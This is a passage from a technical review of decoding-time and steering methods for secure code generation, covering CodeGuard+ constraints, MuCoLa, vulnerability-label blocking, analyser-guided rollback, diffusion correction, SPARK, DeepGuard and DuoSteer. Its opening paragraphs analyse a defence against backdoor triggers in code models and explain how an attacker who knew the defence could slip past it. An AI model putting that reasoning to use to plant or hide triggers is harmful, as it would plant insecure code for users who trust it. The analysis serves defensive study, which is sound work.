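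The paper also claims a mathematical limit on any trigger of this kind. If a trigger shifts the logits by $\Delta$ and $D \approx \Delta$, the shift that remains after the defence is $\Delta e^{-\beta\Delta}$, which never exceeds $1/(\beta e)$, or 0.25. But $D$ averages over the whole vocabulary. A trigger that raised one logit by 10 and left the other 49,999 unchanged would give $D = 0.045$, and 9.4 of the 10 would remain. The low attack rates suggest that the tested triggers shifted many logits at once, but an attacker who knew the defence could try to shift fewer.

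A trigger made of functional requirements, such as a rare combination of reset type and bit width, would appear in both readings and cause no disagreement. The defence could also undermine honest requests for security, because the extractor deliberately removes words like "security", which is one of the tested triggers. If asking for secure code substantially changes the model's predictions, the system treats that change as suspicious and suppresses it.

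## Keyword constraints and energy functions for secure code

A programmer who knows that a task invites a certain flaw can guard against it with keyword constraints, such as requiring the program to contain `snprintf` and forbidding `sprintf`. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, the paper that introduced CodeGuard+, enforced such constraints with a left-to-right search and with MuCoLa, the relative of COLD that updates token embeddings. This is the most direct test of COLD's family of methods on secure code, and the left-to-right search did much better than MuCoLa.

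### From a security rule to a phrase

The CodeGuard+ developers wrote constraints for all 91 prompts in the benchmark. Each constraint is a keyword or a short template whose variable names come from the prompt.

| Flaw | Required phrase | Forbidden phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Writing past the end of a buffer | `snprintf` | `sprintf` |
| Out-of-bounds read | `if ({i} >= 0 && {i} < {size})` | none |
| SQL injection | none | `+ {var}`, `format({var})`, `% {var}`, `'%s'` |
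| Loading untrusted data | `yaml.safe_load` | `yaml.load` |
| Unchecked memory allocation | `if (p == NULL)` | none |
| Use of memory after its release | none | `buffer` |

`snprintf` writes at most a specified number of characters, while `sprintf` can write past the end of the buffer. The fix is a safe library function for 42 of the prompts, input validation for 19, separating data from commands for 12, and a bounds check for 6.

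A required or forbidden phrase only approximates a security rule. `if (!p)` is as safe as `if (p == NULL)` but does not satisfy the constraint. For one prompt, the required phrase is `memcpy`, which is safe only if the program also passes the right length. The list for SQL injection omits formatted strings, so `f"DELETE FROM users WHERE email = '{email}'"` contains no forbidden phrase but still lets an attacker inject a command.

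### Constrained Beam Sampling

The left-to-right method keeps 25 partial programs, or beams, and repeats three steps:

1. It extends the beams by sampling from the base model's next-token probabilities, leaving out any token that might lead to a forbidden phrase.
2. It also extends beams by force, adding the next token of a required phrase whatever its probability.
3. It groups all the candidates by how much of the required phrases they contain, and fills the 25 places with the most probable candidates from each group.

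The grouping stops more probable beams from displacing the forced ones. Suppose the search keeps only two beams, and a function body could begin with `return` (probability 0.6), `int` (0.3) or `if` (0.1). Ordinary beam search would keep `return` and `int`. If the program must contain the bounds-check template, the grouped version keeps `return` because it is the most probable start that makes no progress on the template, and `if` because it is the template's first token. After a few more forced tokens, the base model is likely to give the rest of the check a high probability even without forcing.

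Forcing can begin at any step, so the method tries the check in many places and uses the base model's probabilities to choose which version to keep. The rules don't require the check to come before the array access.

### The adapted MuCoLa energy

For MuCoLa, each phrase needs a differentiable function that is low when the phrase is present. If the phrase has the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_l$, the function is

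$$f_w(y) = -\frac{1}{l}\sum_{u=1}^{l} \ln \pi_{n+u}(w_u)$$

where $\pi_{n+u}(w_u)$ is close to 1 if the vector at position $n+u$ lies near the embedding of $w_u$. The system samples the starting position $n$ at random during the run, so that the phrase can settle anywhere in the program. The phrase counts as present when $f_w$ is at or below a threshold $\epsilon_w$.

Ordinary MuCoLa handles only required phrases. The CodeGuard+ developers added a term with the opposite sign for forbidden ones:

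$$E(y) = -\ln P(y \mid x) + \sum_{i \in \text{required}} \lambda_i\,(f_i - \epsilon_i) + \sum_{j \in \text{forbidden}} \lambda_j\,(\epsilon_j - f_j)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and each λ is one of MuCoLa's usual multipliers. The energy rises when a required phrase is missing ($f_i > \epsilon_i$) or a forbidden phrase is present ($f_j < \epsilon_j$). The developers ran the method for up to 500 iterations.

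MuCoLa works only with models that use the same embedding table for input and output, so the developers could run it on just one of their models, StarCoder2-3B. They also had to retune it, because earlier tests had used only GPT-2 models. For example, they cut the minimum step size from 0.1 to 0.03 because the optimisation hardly converged at 0.1.

### Results on StarCoder2-3B

| Decoding method | pass@1 | secure@1 among passing | secure-pass@1 | Older security rate |
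|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 70.80 | 52.13 | 38.88 | 55.43 |
| Beam sampling | 77.62 | 47.89 | 46.12 | 55.80 |
| Constrained Beam Sampling | 70.79 | 59.76 | 59.56 | 70.79 |
| MuCoLa | 46.07 | 66.66 | 39.60 | 80.17 |

Constrained Beam Sampling raised secure-pass@1 by 13.44 percentage points over ordinary beam sampling, or about 12 of the 91 prompts. MuCoLa had the highest security rate but did no better on secure-pass@1 than plain nucleus sampling, since their confidence intervals overlap. MuCoLa produced far fewer working programs than Constrained Beam Sampling, although a similar share of them were secure (86% compared with 84%, calculated by dividing secure-pass@1 by pass@1).

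The scoring rules explain at most part of this gap. The developers gave a prompt zero on every measure if no output satisfied its constraints within 30 attempts for MuCoLa or 100 for the beam method. But MuCoLa averaged 80.17% on the older security rate, so at most a fifth of the prompts can have scored zero. Even if a fifth did, MuCoLa's pass@1 on the remaining prompts would be about 57%, well below the 71% of nucleus sampling.

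### Why MuCoLa struggled with code

CodeGuard+ gives three reasons, one of which is the length of the constraints. In tests on prose, a keyword is typically a single token, whereas a bounds check takes around ten. Because $f_w$ averages over the phrase, each token of a ten-token template gets a tenth of the pull a single keyword would get from the same multiplier.

MuCoLa also had trouble distinguishing `[` from `(`, an error that breaks code even though it would matter little in prose. A plausible explanation is that MuCoLa moves through embedding space and then picks the nearest token, and similar punctuation marks may lie close together there.

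The last reason is that a null check protects a program only if it comes before the pointer is used. A keyword such as "book" can come early or late in a sentence, as in "The book is great" and "I like this book." The energy function rewards the phrase wherever it appears, so only the base model's probability discourages a check that comes too late.

*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) favours generating a whole program at once, as COLD does, because an unfinished program cannot yet be judged insecure. It points to diffusion models as a way forward. But the adapted energy measured only whether certain phrases were present, not whether the whole program was secure. A left-to-right search can check for phrases just as well. The results are therefore strong evidence against MuCoLa with phrase constraints, but weaker evidence against whole-program generation.

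### The other models

Constrained Beam Sampling raised secure-pass@1 above ordinary beam sampling for all seven open models, with gains from 8.55 points (Llama 3 8B) to 17.48 points (CodeGen 2.7B). Scores under Constrained Beam Sampling ranged from 46.26% for SVEN to 60.85% for CodeLlama 34B. The 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2 scored within two points of CodeLlama 34B, so model size made little difference once the constraints supplied the security knowledge.

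The larger gains in security came with some loss of correctness. Pass@1 hardly moved for CodeGen but fell by 11.81 points for CodeLlama.

Constraints also worked better than SVEN's trained prefix. CodeGen reached 51.25% with constraints alone, compared with 36.30% for the prefix with ordinary beam sampling and 46.26% for both together. Adding the prefix made the constrained system worse, probably because the prefix lowers the share of programs that work.

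The paper emphasises that six constrained open models beat GPT-4, which scored 47.45%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the comparison was uneven because it was given neither the constraints nor an explicit request for secure code.

### How fair the comparison is

The developers wrote each constraint knowing which flaw the prompt was likely to cause. They say this requires no more than an undergraduate course in security, which is probably true of writing the constraints. Recognising which flaw threatens an ordinary task is harder, and the experiment assumes this has already been done. The developers also stress that constraints need no training data and work on flaws missing from SVEN's data. On those flaws, constrained CodeGen scored 44.26% and SVEN with ordinary beam sampling scored 27.88%. However, the flaws were not really new to constrained CodeGen, because it had a hand-written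 constraint for every prompt.

Someone who knows that a program should call `snprintf` could say so in the prompt, but none of the unconstrained models got that instruction. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the decoding method and how much from the information in the constraints.

The system also benefited from repeated generation. For each prompt, it discarded outputs that broke the constraints and continued until it had ten valid ones or reached its limit. If a quarter of outputs were valid, ten results would take 40 generations. A real user could do the same, since a program can check for a phrase automatically, but the ordinary methods had no such filter. Testing nucleus sampling with the same phrase check would have shown whether the special search was necessary. The developers acknowledge the extra computing time and suggest automatically mining constraints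 from real projects as future work.

### Learning labels for vulnerable lines and then blocking them

An earlier method learns what to avoid from examples. Storhaug, Li and Hu (2023), in *Efficient Avoidance of Vulnerabilities in Auto-completed Smart Contract Code Using Vulnerability-constrained Decoding*, applied it to smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and are very hard to change after release. They added ten tokens, one for each type of vulnerability, to the vocabulary of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They then fine-tuned the model on 941 vulnerable lines, each preceded by the matching token, so that it learned to write the token before a vulnerable line.

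During generation, the system sets the logits of all ten labels to $-\infty$. If the model would write a label with probability $q$, the probability of the next line is normally

$$P(\text{line}) = q\,P(\text{line} \mid \text{label}) + (1-q)\,P(\text{line} \mid \text{no label})$$

Blocking the labels removes the first term and leaves $P(\text{line} \mid \text{no label})$. A model that always labelled vulnerable lines would then never write them, but blocking doesn't prevent vulnerable lines that a model writes without a label.

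Storhaug and colleagues cut 176 vulnerable contracts just above the flawed line and let the model complete them. Without blocking, 129 completions were vulnerable, and the model had labelled 60 of those as vulnerable. The researchers then kept only one case of each vulnerability type per contract, which left 58 labelled and 35 unlabelled cases, a detection rate of 62%. With the labels blocked, 39 cases became secure, which is 67% of the labelled cases and 42% of all 93.

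Removing repeated cases improved the result considerably, because it dropped 34 missed vulnerabilities but only 2 detected ones. The researchers justify the removal by suggesting the model had memorised some repeated code. On the original 129 cases, the detection rate was 47%, and blocking would have fixed about 31% if it had worked equally well on all 60 labelled cases.

Many of the secure completions were also useless. In around half of the examples, the model wrote only blank space where the vulnerable code had been. Storhaug and colleagues argue that no code is better than vulnerable code, which is reasonable for suggestions in an editor, but a blank would fail secure-pass@1. In one of the more successful examples, the model used a status variable instead of a timestamp that an attacker could manipulate. This change may also have removed the refund deadline, but there were no unit tests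 to check.

The main advantage is speed. The labelling step took one hour on four GPUs, whereas training the contract model had taken more than seven days on ten GPUs. On ordinary contracts, similarity to human-written code barely changed, with the BLEU score falling from 0.557 to 0.544.

### Checking unfinished programs

Recent work replaces phrases with tools that analyse what the code does. This is difficult because, as *Generative Compilation* (2026) explains, compilers expect complete programs. The paper's method "seals" an unfinished program, turning it into a complete one that an ordinary compiler can check, and then maps any error back to the original text.

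Constrained decoding tests whether a safe completion still exists, so it does not reject a function just because its check has not been generated yet. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes a version for data types, which rejects a token if no continuation could give the program valid types. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that masking tokens in this way can distort the model's distribution, a problem that other per-token methods share.

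*AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to three kinds of error in C: using a null pointer, dividing by zero and reading a variable before it has a value. The system translates the unfinished program into logical constraints and uses a solver to check whether any error-free completion remains. After `int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;`, no error-free completion remains, because later code cannot undo the use of an unchecked pointer or a possible division by zero.

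In tests with CodeLlama 13B on 77 programming tasks, 22% to 25% of the solver's checks reached the five-second limit. When that happened, the system accepted the token provisionally and relied on later checks to confirm it. Successful checks typically took one to two seconds, which is slow for a single token, so Maghera and colleagues suggest checking at the end of each statement instead.

They also found that rejecting one token can come too late. If the system rejects the bracket in `arr[`, the model can still turn `arr` into a null check. But once the model has written the asterisk in `*arr`, it has to dereference some pointer, and if none is safe, there is no safe way to complete the program.

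*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* solves that problem by backtracking. Its system runs Semgrep, a pattern-based analyser with a general set of 225 rules, whenever the model completes a line. If Semgrep raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and some advice to the prompt, and lets the model continue. This requires neither access to logits nor rules written for individual prompts.

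On RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag their solutions, the rollback method raised DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's share of working, secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4%. It used 1.7 times as many output tokens as the unguided model. When the same model criticised and revised its own program without an analyser, the share reached 63.5%, but this took 18.3 times as many output tokens as the unguided model. Neither of the two Qwen2.5 models improved significantly. A language model judged these programs, so small differences deserve little weight.

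The approach can also break working code. One Semgrep rule warns against making a server reachable from every network address, but the web tasks in a second benchmark explicitly required this. The models followed the alert in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. The share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's applications that both worked and were secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

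Scoring can also overstate security gains. On RiskyPy, guidance from analysers significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but the independent judge confirmed a significant security gain in only 2. The CodeGuard+ results could have a similar bias, because CodeQL and Sonar may check for some of the same functions that the constraints require or forbid.

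Missing checks remain hard to detect. *SPLASH* (2026) notes that analysers flag dangerous code well, but a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match.

### Correcting a whole program during diffusion

Shao, Cardei and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models*, return to COLD's idea of revising the whole text, but without soft sequences or gradients for security. Their base model, Dream-Coder 7B, starts from a program made entirely of blanks and fills them in over 256 steps. At several points along the way, the system does the following:

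1. It takes the model's current best guess for every position, which gives a complete draft.
2. A static analyser looks for vulnerabilities in the draft and reports where they are.
3. If existing code is dangerous, the system turns that code back into blanks. If a check is missing, it inserts new blanks near the place where the check belongs.
4. It adds a hint about the repair to the prompt, and the model fills in the blanks during the remaining steps.

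This avoids MuCoLa's difficulties. The system works with real tokens, so it does not confuse brackets with similar embeddings, and the analyser determines where a check should go.

On CWEval, the share of single attempts that were both working and secure rose from 12.0% to 34.3%, while asking for secure code in the prompt raised it only to 13.9%. The share of working programs also rose, from 26.9% to 39.8%. The analysis added 2.3% to the average generation time, and a typical correction changed 12 tokens.

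A left-to-right model still did better. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B scored 21.3% unaided and 39.8% after rewriting each program once using the analyser's report, though the rewrites changed a median of 113 tokens. DeepSeek-Coder was already better at programming, so the comparison does not show which correction method is better. On LLMSecEval+, a second security benchmark, the two methods were closer, at 24.7% for diffusion and 26.0% for rewriting. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their system inherits the analyser's false alarms and blind spots.

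## Fixed token biases and hidden-state steering for secure code

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) reports that when code models were asked whether a program was vulnerable, their answers were mostly little better than guessing. Simple classifiers trained on the same models' hidden states did much better. Several methods use this internal information to steer generation. Because they don't run a second model at every token, they need less compute than an expert and an anti-expert, but the simplest of them make the same adjustment regardless of the code.

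### SPARK: one bias for every position

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, built SPARK from pairs of secure and insecure programs. The base model reads each program, and the system records its final hidden state at the last token. If $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$ are the averages for secure and insecure programs, and $W$ is the output layer, which turns hidden states into logits, then

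$$\delta = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\lVert \bar h^+ - \bar h^- \rVert}, \qquad b = W\delta$$

The vector $b$ has one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the system adds $b$ to the logits at every step. Since $W(h+\delta) = Wh + W\delta$, adding $b$ has the same effect as moving each final hidden state one unit in the "secure" direction.

The bias multiplies the odds of token $u$ against token $v$ by $e^{b_u - b_v}$ at every position in every program. DExperts instead uses the difference $z^+ - z^-$, which changes with the text. The C function `strcpy`, which copies a string without checking its length, is dangerous when the destination might be too small and harmless when the program has just allocated enough space. A fixed bias against `strcpy` discourages both uses equally. It also cannot ensure that the model passes the right length to `strncpy`, the usual replacement.

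SPARK's second component adds short descriptions of likely CWEs to the prompt and accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The table shows the percentage of programs that a trained judge classed as safe, with 142 tasks per language.

| Version | CodeLlama 7B, C++ | CodeLlama 7B, Java | CodeLlama 7B, Python | Llama 3 8B, C++ | Llama 3 8B, Java | Llama 3 8B, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
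| Without SPARK | 2.1 | 40.8 | 17.6 | 4.9 | 41.6 | 32.4 |
| Bias only | 1.4 | 45.1 | 19.7 | 4.9 | 41.6 | 31.7 |
| CWE prompt only | 71.1 | 97.2 | 50.0 | 12.7 | 69.7 | 56.3 |
| Both | 81.0 | 97.9 | 50.7 | 12.0 | 72.5 | 59.2 |

On its own, the bias never changes a score by more than about six programs. Across all 18 combinations of model and language, the CWE prompt alone averages 62.9% and the full system 63.8%. More than half of this difference comes from CodeLlama on C++, and the two Gemma 3 models score the same with and without the bias.

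The bias may be too small. Because $\delta$ has length 1, no token's logit can move by more than the length of its row in $W$. With greedy decoding, such a shift changes the output only where two leading tokens are almost tied.

A revised version of the paper renames the system BRACE, removes the bias and keeps only the prompt. Across the models tested, BRACE raised the average share of working, secure programs on CWEval from 49.7% to 69.6%. This is evidence that telling a model which flaw to avoid helps, but it doesn't show that a fixed bias does.

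A useless program could count as safe in the table's scores, because no unit tests checked whether the programs worked. The judge was right on 83.8% of 142 hand-labelled Python programs written with SPARK, compared with 43.0% for CodeQL.

### DeepGuard: a bias whose strength depends on the prompt

*DEEPGUARD* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a logit bias with training. It fine-tunes the code model with LoRA on SVEN's 803 function pairs and trains a small classifier on the model's top four layers to score secure code higher than vulnerable code. During training, the system also keeps a score for every token, raising it when the token appears in secure code and lowering it when the token appears in vulnerable code. These scores, $T$, stay between −1 and 1.

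Before generation, the classifier reads the prompt and gives it an average security score $\bar s$ between 0 and 1. The bias is then

$$b = (1 - \bar s)\,\frac{T}{\max |T|}$$

and stays the same for the whole program. A risky-looking prompt makes the bias stronger, but the prompt has no influence on which tokens the bias favours.

The learned scores show the limits of this design. The token `format` has the lowest possible score, −1.00, because programmers often use it to paste user input into commands. The bias therefore also discourages using it to print a price with two decimals. `subprocess` scores 0.75, yet both of these lines use it:

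```python
subprocess.check_output(f'ls {dirname}', shell=True)
subprocess.check_output(['ls', dirname])
```

Only the first lets an attacker run other commands. The bias can still help here if it lowers the logit of the formatted string. It helps less when a check is missing. In the earlier array example, `if` and `return` both score 1.00, so the bias would not change the choice between starting with a bounds check and returning the element immediately.

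Huang and colleagues tested DeepGuard on CodeGuard+ prompts covering the nine CWEs in the training data. The paper gives the number of prompts as 18 but lists 17. The table shows secure-pass@1 in percent, with 100 programs per prompt. "Constrained decoding" is the CodeGuard+ developers' method.

| Model | Unsteered | Security prompt | SVEN | CoSec | Constrained decoding | DeepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
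| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 69.59 | 62.29 | 70.47 | 63.06 | 71.18 | 80.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.88 | 70.24 | 61.12 | 64.12 | 70.29 | 73.35 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 57.00 | 58.53 | 61.00 | 59.18 | 76.47 | 68.82 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 68.76 | 64.59 | 68.06 | 62.18 | 75.82 | 70.35 |
| Seed-Coder 8B | 61.76 | 74.47 | 74.24 | 62.82 | 63.82 | 80.71 |

DeepGuard beat SVEN on all five models. Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 11.9%, a relative figure equivalent to 7.8 percentage points. The 10.3-point lead on Qwen2.5-Coder 3B equals fewer than two of the 17 prompts. Constrained decoding did better on both DeepSeek models, but it needs a hand-written constraint for each prompt.

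In an experiment on Seed-Coder 8B, the trained model scored 61.47% with the bias switched off, almost the same as the original model. So the bias was essential to the gain on this model. The gain also depended on what the classifier learned in training, since replacing the learned token scores with random numbers gave 61.06%.

The effect is surprisingly large for a bias that can change a logit by at most 1. One likely reason is the low sampling temperature of 0.1. If the system divides the logits by the temperature after adding the bias, a difference of 1 becomes 10, which multiplies the odds between two tokens by about 22,000.

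Holding the strength at 0.5 for every prompt lowered secure-pass@1 from 80.71% to 66.88%. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that adapting the strength to each prompt helps. However, most prompts may have received a strength well above 0.5 when it was allowed to vary, so the drop could be due to weaker steering. Testing other fixed values would have helped to separate the two explanations.

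The bias made the models worse at ordinary programming problems. HumanEval pass@1 fell from 62.4% to 56.0% for the trained Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, from 29.4% to 24.5% for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and from 79.6% to 72.1% for Seed-Coder 8B. A user can switch the bias off for tasks with no security risk, but has to know which tasks those are.

The system could recalculate the security score as the program grows. Recalculating it every 64 tokens increased generation time by 38.7%, and recalculating it at every token made generation take about 35 times as long. Recalculation would change only the strength of the bias, because the token scores stay fixed.

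### Steering before the last layer

The last layer may be a poor place to look for security information. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on each layer of their five models, and in four models the security signal peaked before the last layer. For Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, the classifier's confidence fell from 0.89 at the best layer to 0.33 at the last.

An earlier intervention can also have different effects in different contexts. Suppose a method adds $\alpha v$ to the hidden state at a middle layer. For a small change, the logits shift by approximately

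$$\Delta z \approx \alpha\, J(x_{<t})\, v$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how that hidden state affects each logit, given the text so far. For SPARK's bias, $J$ is always $W$. At a middle layer it depends on the text, because the remaining layers process the changed state together with everything else. The same vector could therefore favour a bounds check in one function and a query placeholder in another, although nothing guarantees that it will.

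Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, use this approach in its simplest form, which they call Secure Concept Steering. They run the model on pairs of code samples that differ mainly in security, subtract the average hidden state for insecure code from the average for secure code, and add the result to one layer during generation:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\,(\bar h_\ell^+ - \bar h_\ell^-)$$

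Wendlinger and colleagues found that a model's hidden states often indicated a flaw while the model was writing it. The states also differed between kinds of flaw, such as memory errors and poor input validation. They report better results than earlier methods on several secure-coding benchmarks without loss of functional correctness. The intervention is always on, so it also steers the model when the code is already secure.

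Mixture of Corrections, the method that Yu and colleagues developed, steers only when it detects a risk. They trained one linear classifier for each of SVEN's nine CWEs, using about 50 to 150 examples per classifier. At every token, the system does the following:

1. It reads the hidden state at the layer where the classifiers worked best.
2. Each classifier predicts whether the state belongs to code with its type of flaw.
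3. For each flaw detected, the system adds a correction vector $\Delta s_j$ to the hidden state, multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the program gets longer.

They tried four ways of finding the correction. The first uses the difference between average states, as in concept steering. The second uses the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, which is the shortest way from the vulnerable side to the secure side. The third finds that direction after compressing the hidden states to fewer dimensions, which removes some noise. The fourth trains a small neural network to predict a correction from the current hidden state, so the direction can change with the context.

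For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the method raised the security ratio by 8.9% and, in a separate test, raised HumanEval pass@1 by 2.1%. Leaving low-risk code alone plausibly avoids the drop in HumanEval scores that DeepGuard's constant bias caused.

The shrinking factor prevents corrections from building up until the text becomes meaningless, but it weakens them from the first generated token, even if risky code appears much later. If the strength halved every 50 tokens, a database query at token 200 would get only a sixteenth of the original correction. Air-Decoding's steering can also fade before a risky line.

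### DuoSteer: separate directions for security and correctness

A layer where a classifier can read a flaw is not necessarily a layer that causes it. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, tested this on attention heads, the units within each layer that move information between positions. They collected 9,342 pairs of secure and vulnerable Python programs from Llama 3.1 8B, covering five CWEs. They then set one head's output to zero at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the secure program changed:

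$$\Delta = \big[\mathcal{L}(\text{secure}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{vulnerable})\big]_{\text{head off}} - \big[\mathcal{L}(\text{secure}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{vulnerable})\big]_{\text{head on}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the average log probability per token. If the preference falls from 0.20 to 0.05 without a head, $\Delta$ is −0.15, and the head normally favours secure code.

The heads with the largest causal effect in this test were rarely the ones that classifiers could read best, and the two rankings had almost no correlation for any CWE. Steering the heads with the largest causal effect reduced vulnerabilities by an average of 14.6 percentage points more than steering the most readable heads. However, every version with a single security vector improved security but reduced correctness.

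DuoSteer adds a second vector to counter this loss. Yan and Yao derive it from programs that are all secure according to CodeQL, by comparing those that work with those that do not. They then find the heads that matter most for correctness. During generation, each chosen head's output $a$ changes as follows:

$$a \leftarrow a + \alpha_s \frac{v_{\text{secure}}}{\sigma}\,[\text{security head}] + \alpha_c \frac{v_{\text{correct}}}{\sigma}\,[\text{correctness head}]$$

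Each bracket is 1 if the head belongs to that group and 0 otherwise, and σ is how much the head's output usually varies. Most chosen heads belong to only one group, which helps explain why a single vector for "secure and correct" worked badly at higher strengths on three of the five CWEs.

On the SecCodePLT benchmark, with 51 to 70 questions per flaw type, DuoSteer lowered the vulnerability rate by an average of 26.9 points and raised correctness by 7.5 points. The gains varied by flaw type. For unsafe deserialization, where a program turns untrusted data into live objects, the vulnerability rate fell from 64.7% to 0% and correctness was 94.1%. For cross-site scripting, the vulnerability rate fell from 54.9% to 3.9%. Correctness there was 82.3%, better than with the security vector alone but below the unsteered model's 90.2%. If the reported average covers these same settings, the vulnerability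 rate for the other three types fell by an average of only about 6 points.

Yan and Yao combine correctness and security into one score by multiplying the correctness rate by the share of programs without a detected flaw. Unlike secure-pass@1, this score does not check which programs pass both tests. If 80% of programs work and 80% are secure, the product is 64%, but the share that are both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. CodeQL labelled the training pairs and also graded the results, so the vectors may partly steer away from patterns that CodeQL recognises. GPT-4.1 scored correctness and agreed well with a human annotator, and unit tests provided a further check for three of the five CWEs.

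### One model or several

The methods differ in how much the context can change the steering, and in what they need beforehand.

| Method | Where it acts | What context can change | Preparation | Extra work per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and anti-expert | Logits | Direction and strength | Train two models | Run two more models |
| SPARK's bias | Logits | Nothing | Average hidden states over code pairs | Add one vector |
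| DeepGuard | Weights and logits | Strength, once per prompt | Fine-tune the model and train a classifier | Add one vector |
| Concept steering | One layer | Effect on the logits | Average hidden states over code pairs | Add one vector |
| Mixture of Corrections | One layer per flaw type | Whether to steer, and against which flaws | Train a small classifier per flaw type | Run the classifiers, add vectors if needed |
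| DuoSteer | Selected attention heads | Effect on the logits | Build code pairs and test heads for each flaw type | Add vectors at the selected heads |

An expert and an anti-expert condition on the whole program so far, which gives them the best chance of distinguishing a safe use of a function from an unsafe one, but only if they learned the difference in training. Hidden-state steering uses the base model's representation of the context, which may be better than a small expert's, but a vector averaged over many programs gives only a general direction. DuoSteer has separate vectors for each type of flaw, so it also requires knowing which type the task is at risk of, while Mixture of Corrections chooses the type automatically.

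The one-model methods need more access to the base model than DExperts does. They compute their vectors from its hidden states, and all except SPARK and DeepGuard also change those states during generation. DExperts needs only next-token scores and a shared vocabulary, so one small expert and anti-expert pair can steer several larger models. Hidden-state vectors depend on the model that produced them, although Yu and colleagues found that theirs often helped related models too.

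In return, they save a lot of computation. In Xu and colleagues' timings, Gemma 3 12B took 662 seconds to complete the C++ test with or without the bias, and computing the bias took a one-time 138 seconds. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B took 0.063 seconds for 20 tokens with DeepGuard, 0.060 without steering, and 0.138 with CoSec. CoSec runs one extra model, and an expert pair would run two.

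None of these experiments included a DExperts pair for code, so the closest direct comparison is with CoSec. DeepGuard beat CoSec on all five models. Dong Li and Meng Yan worked on both methods, so the CoSec baseline is less likely to have been badly configured. SPARK's lead over CoSec, 63.8% to 30.8%, is much weaker evidence because Xu and colleagues used a CodeGen 350M security model to guide Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, although co-decoding normally requires both models to share a tokenizer.
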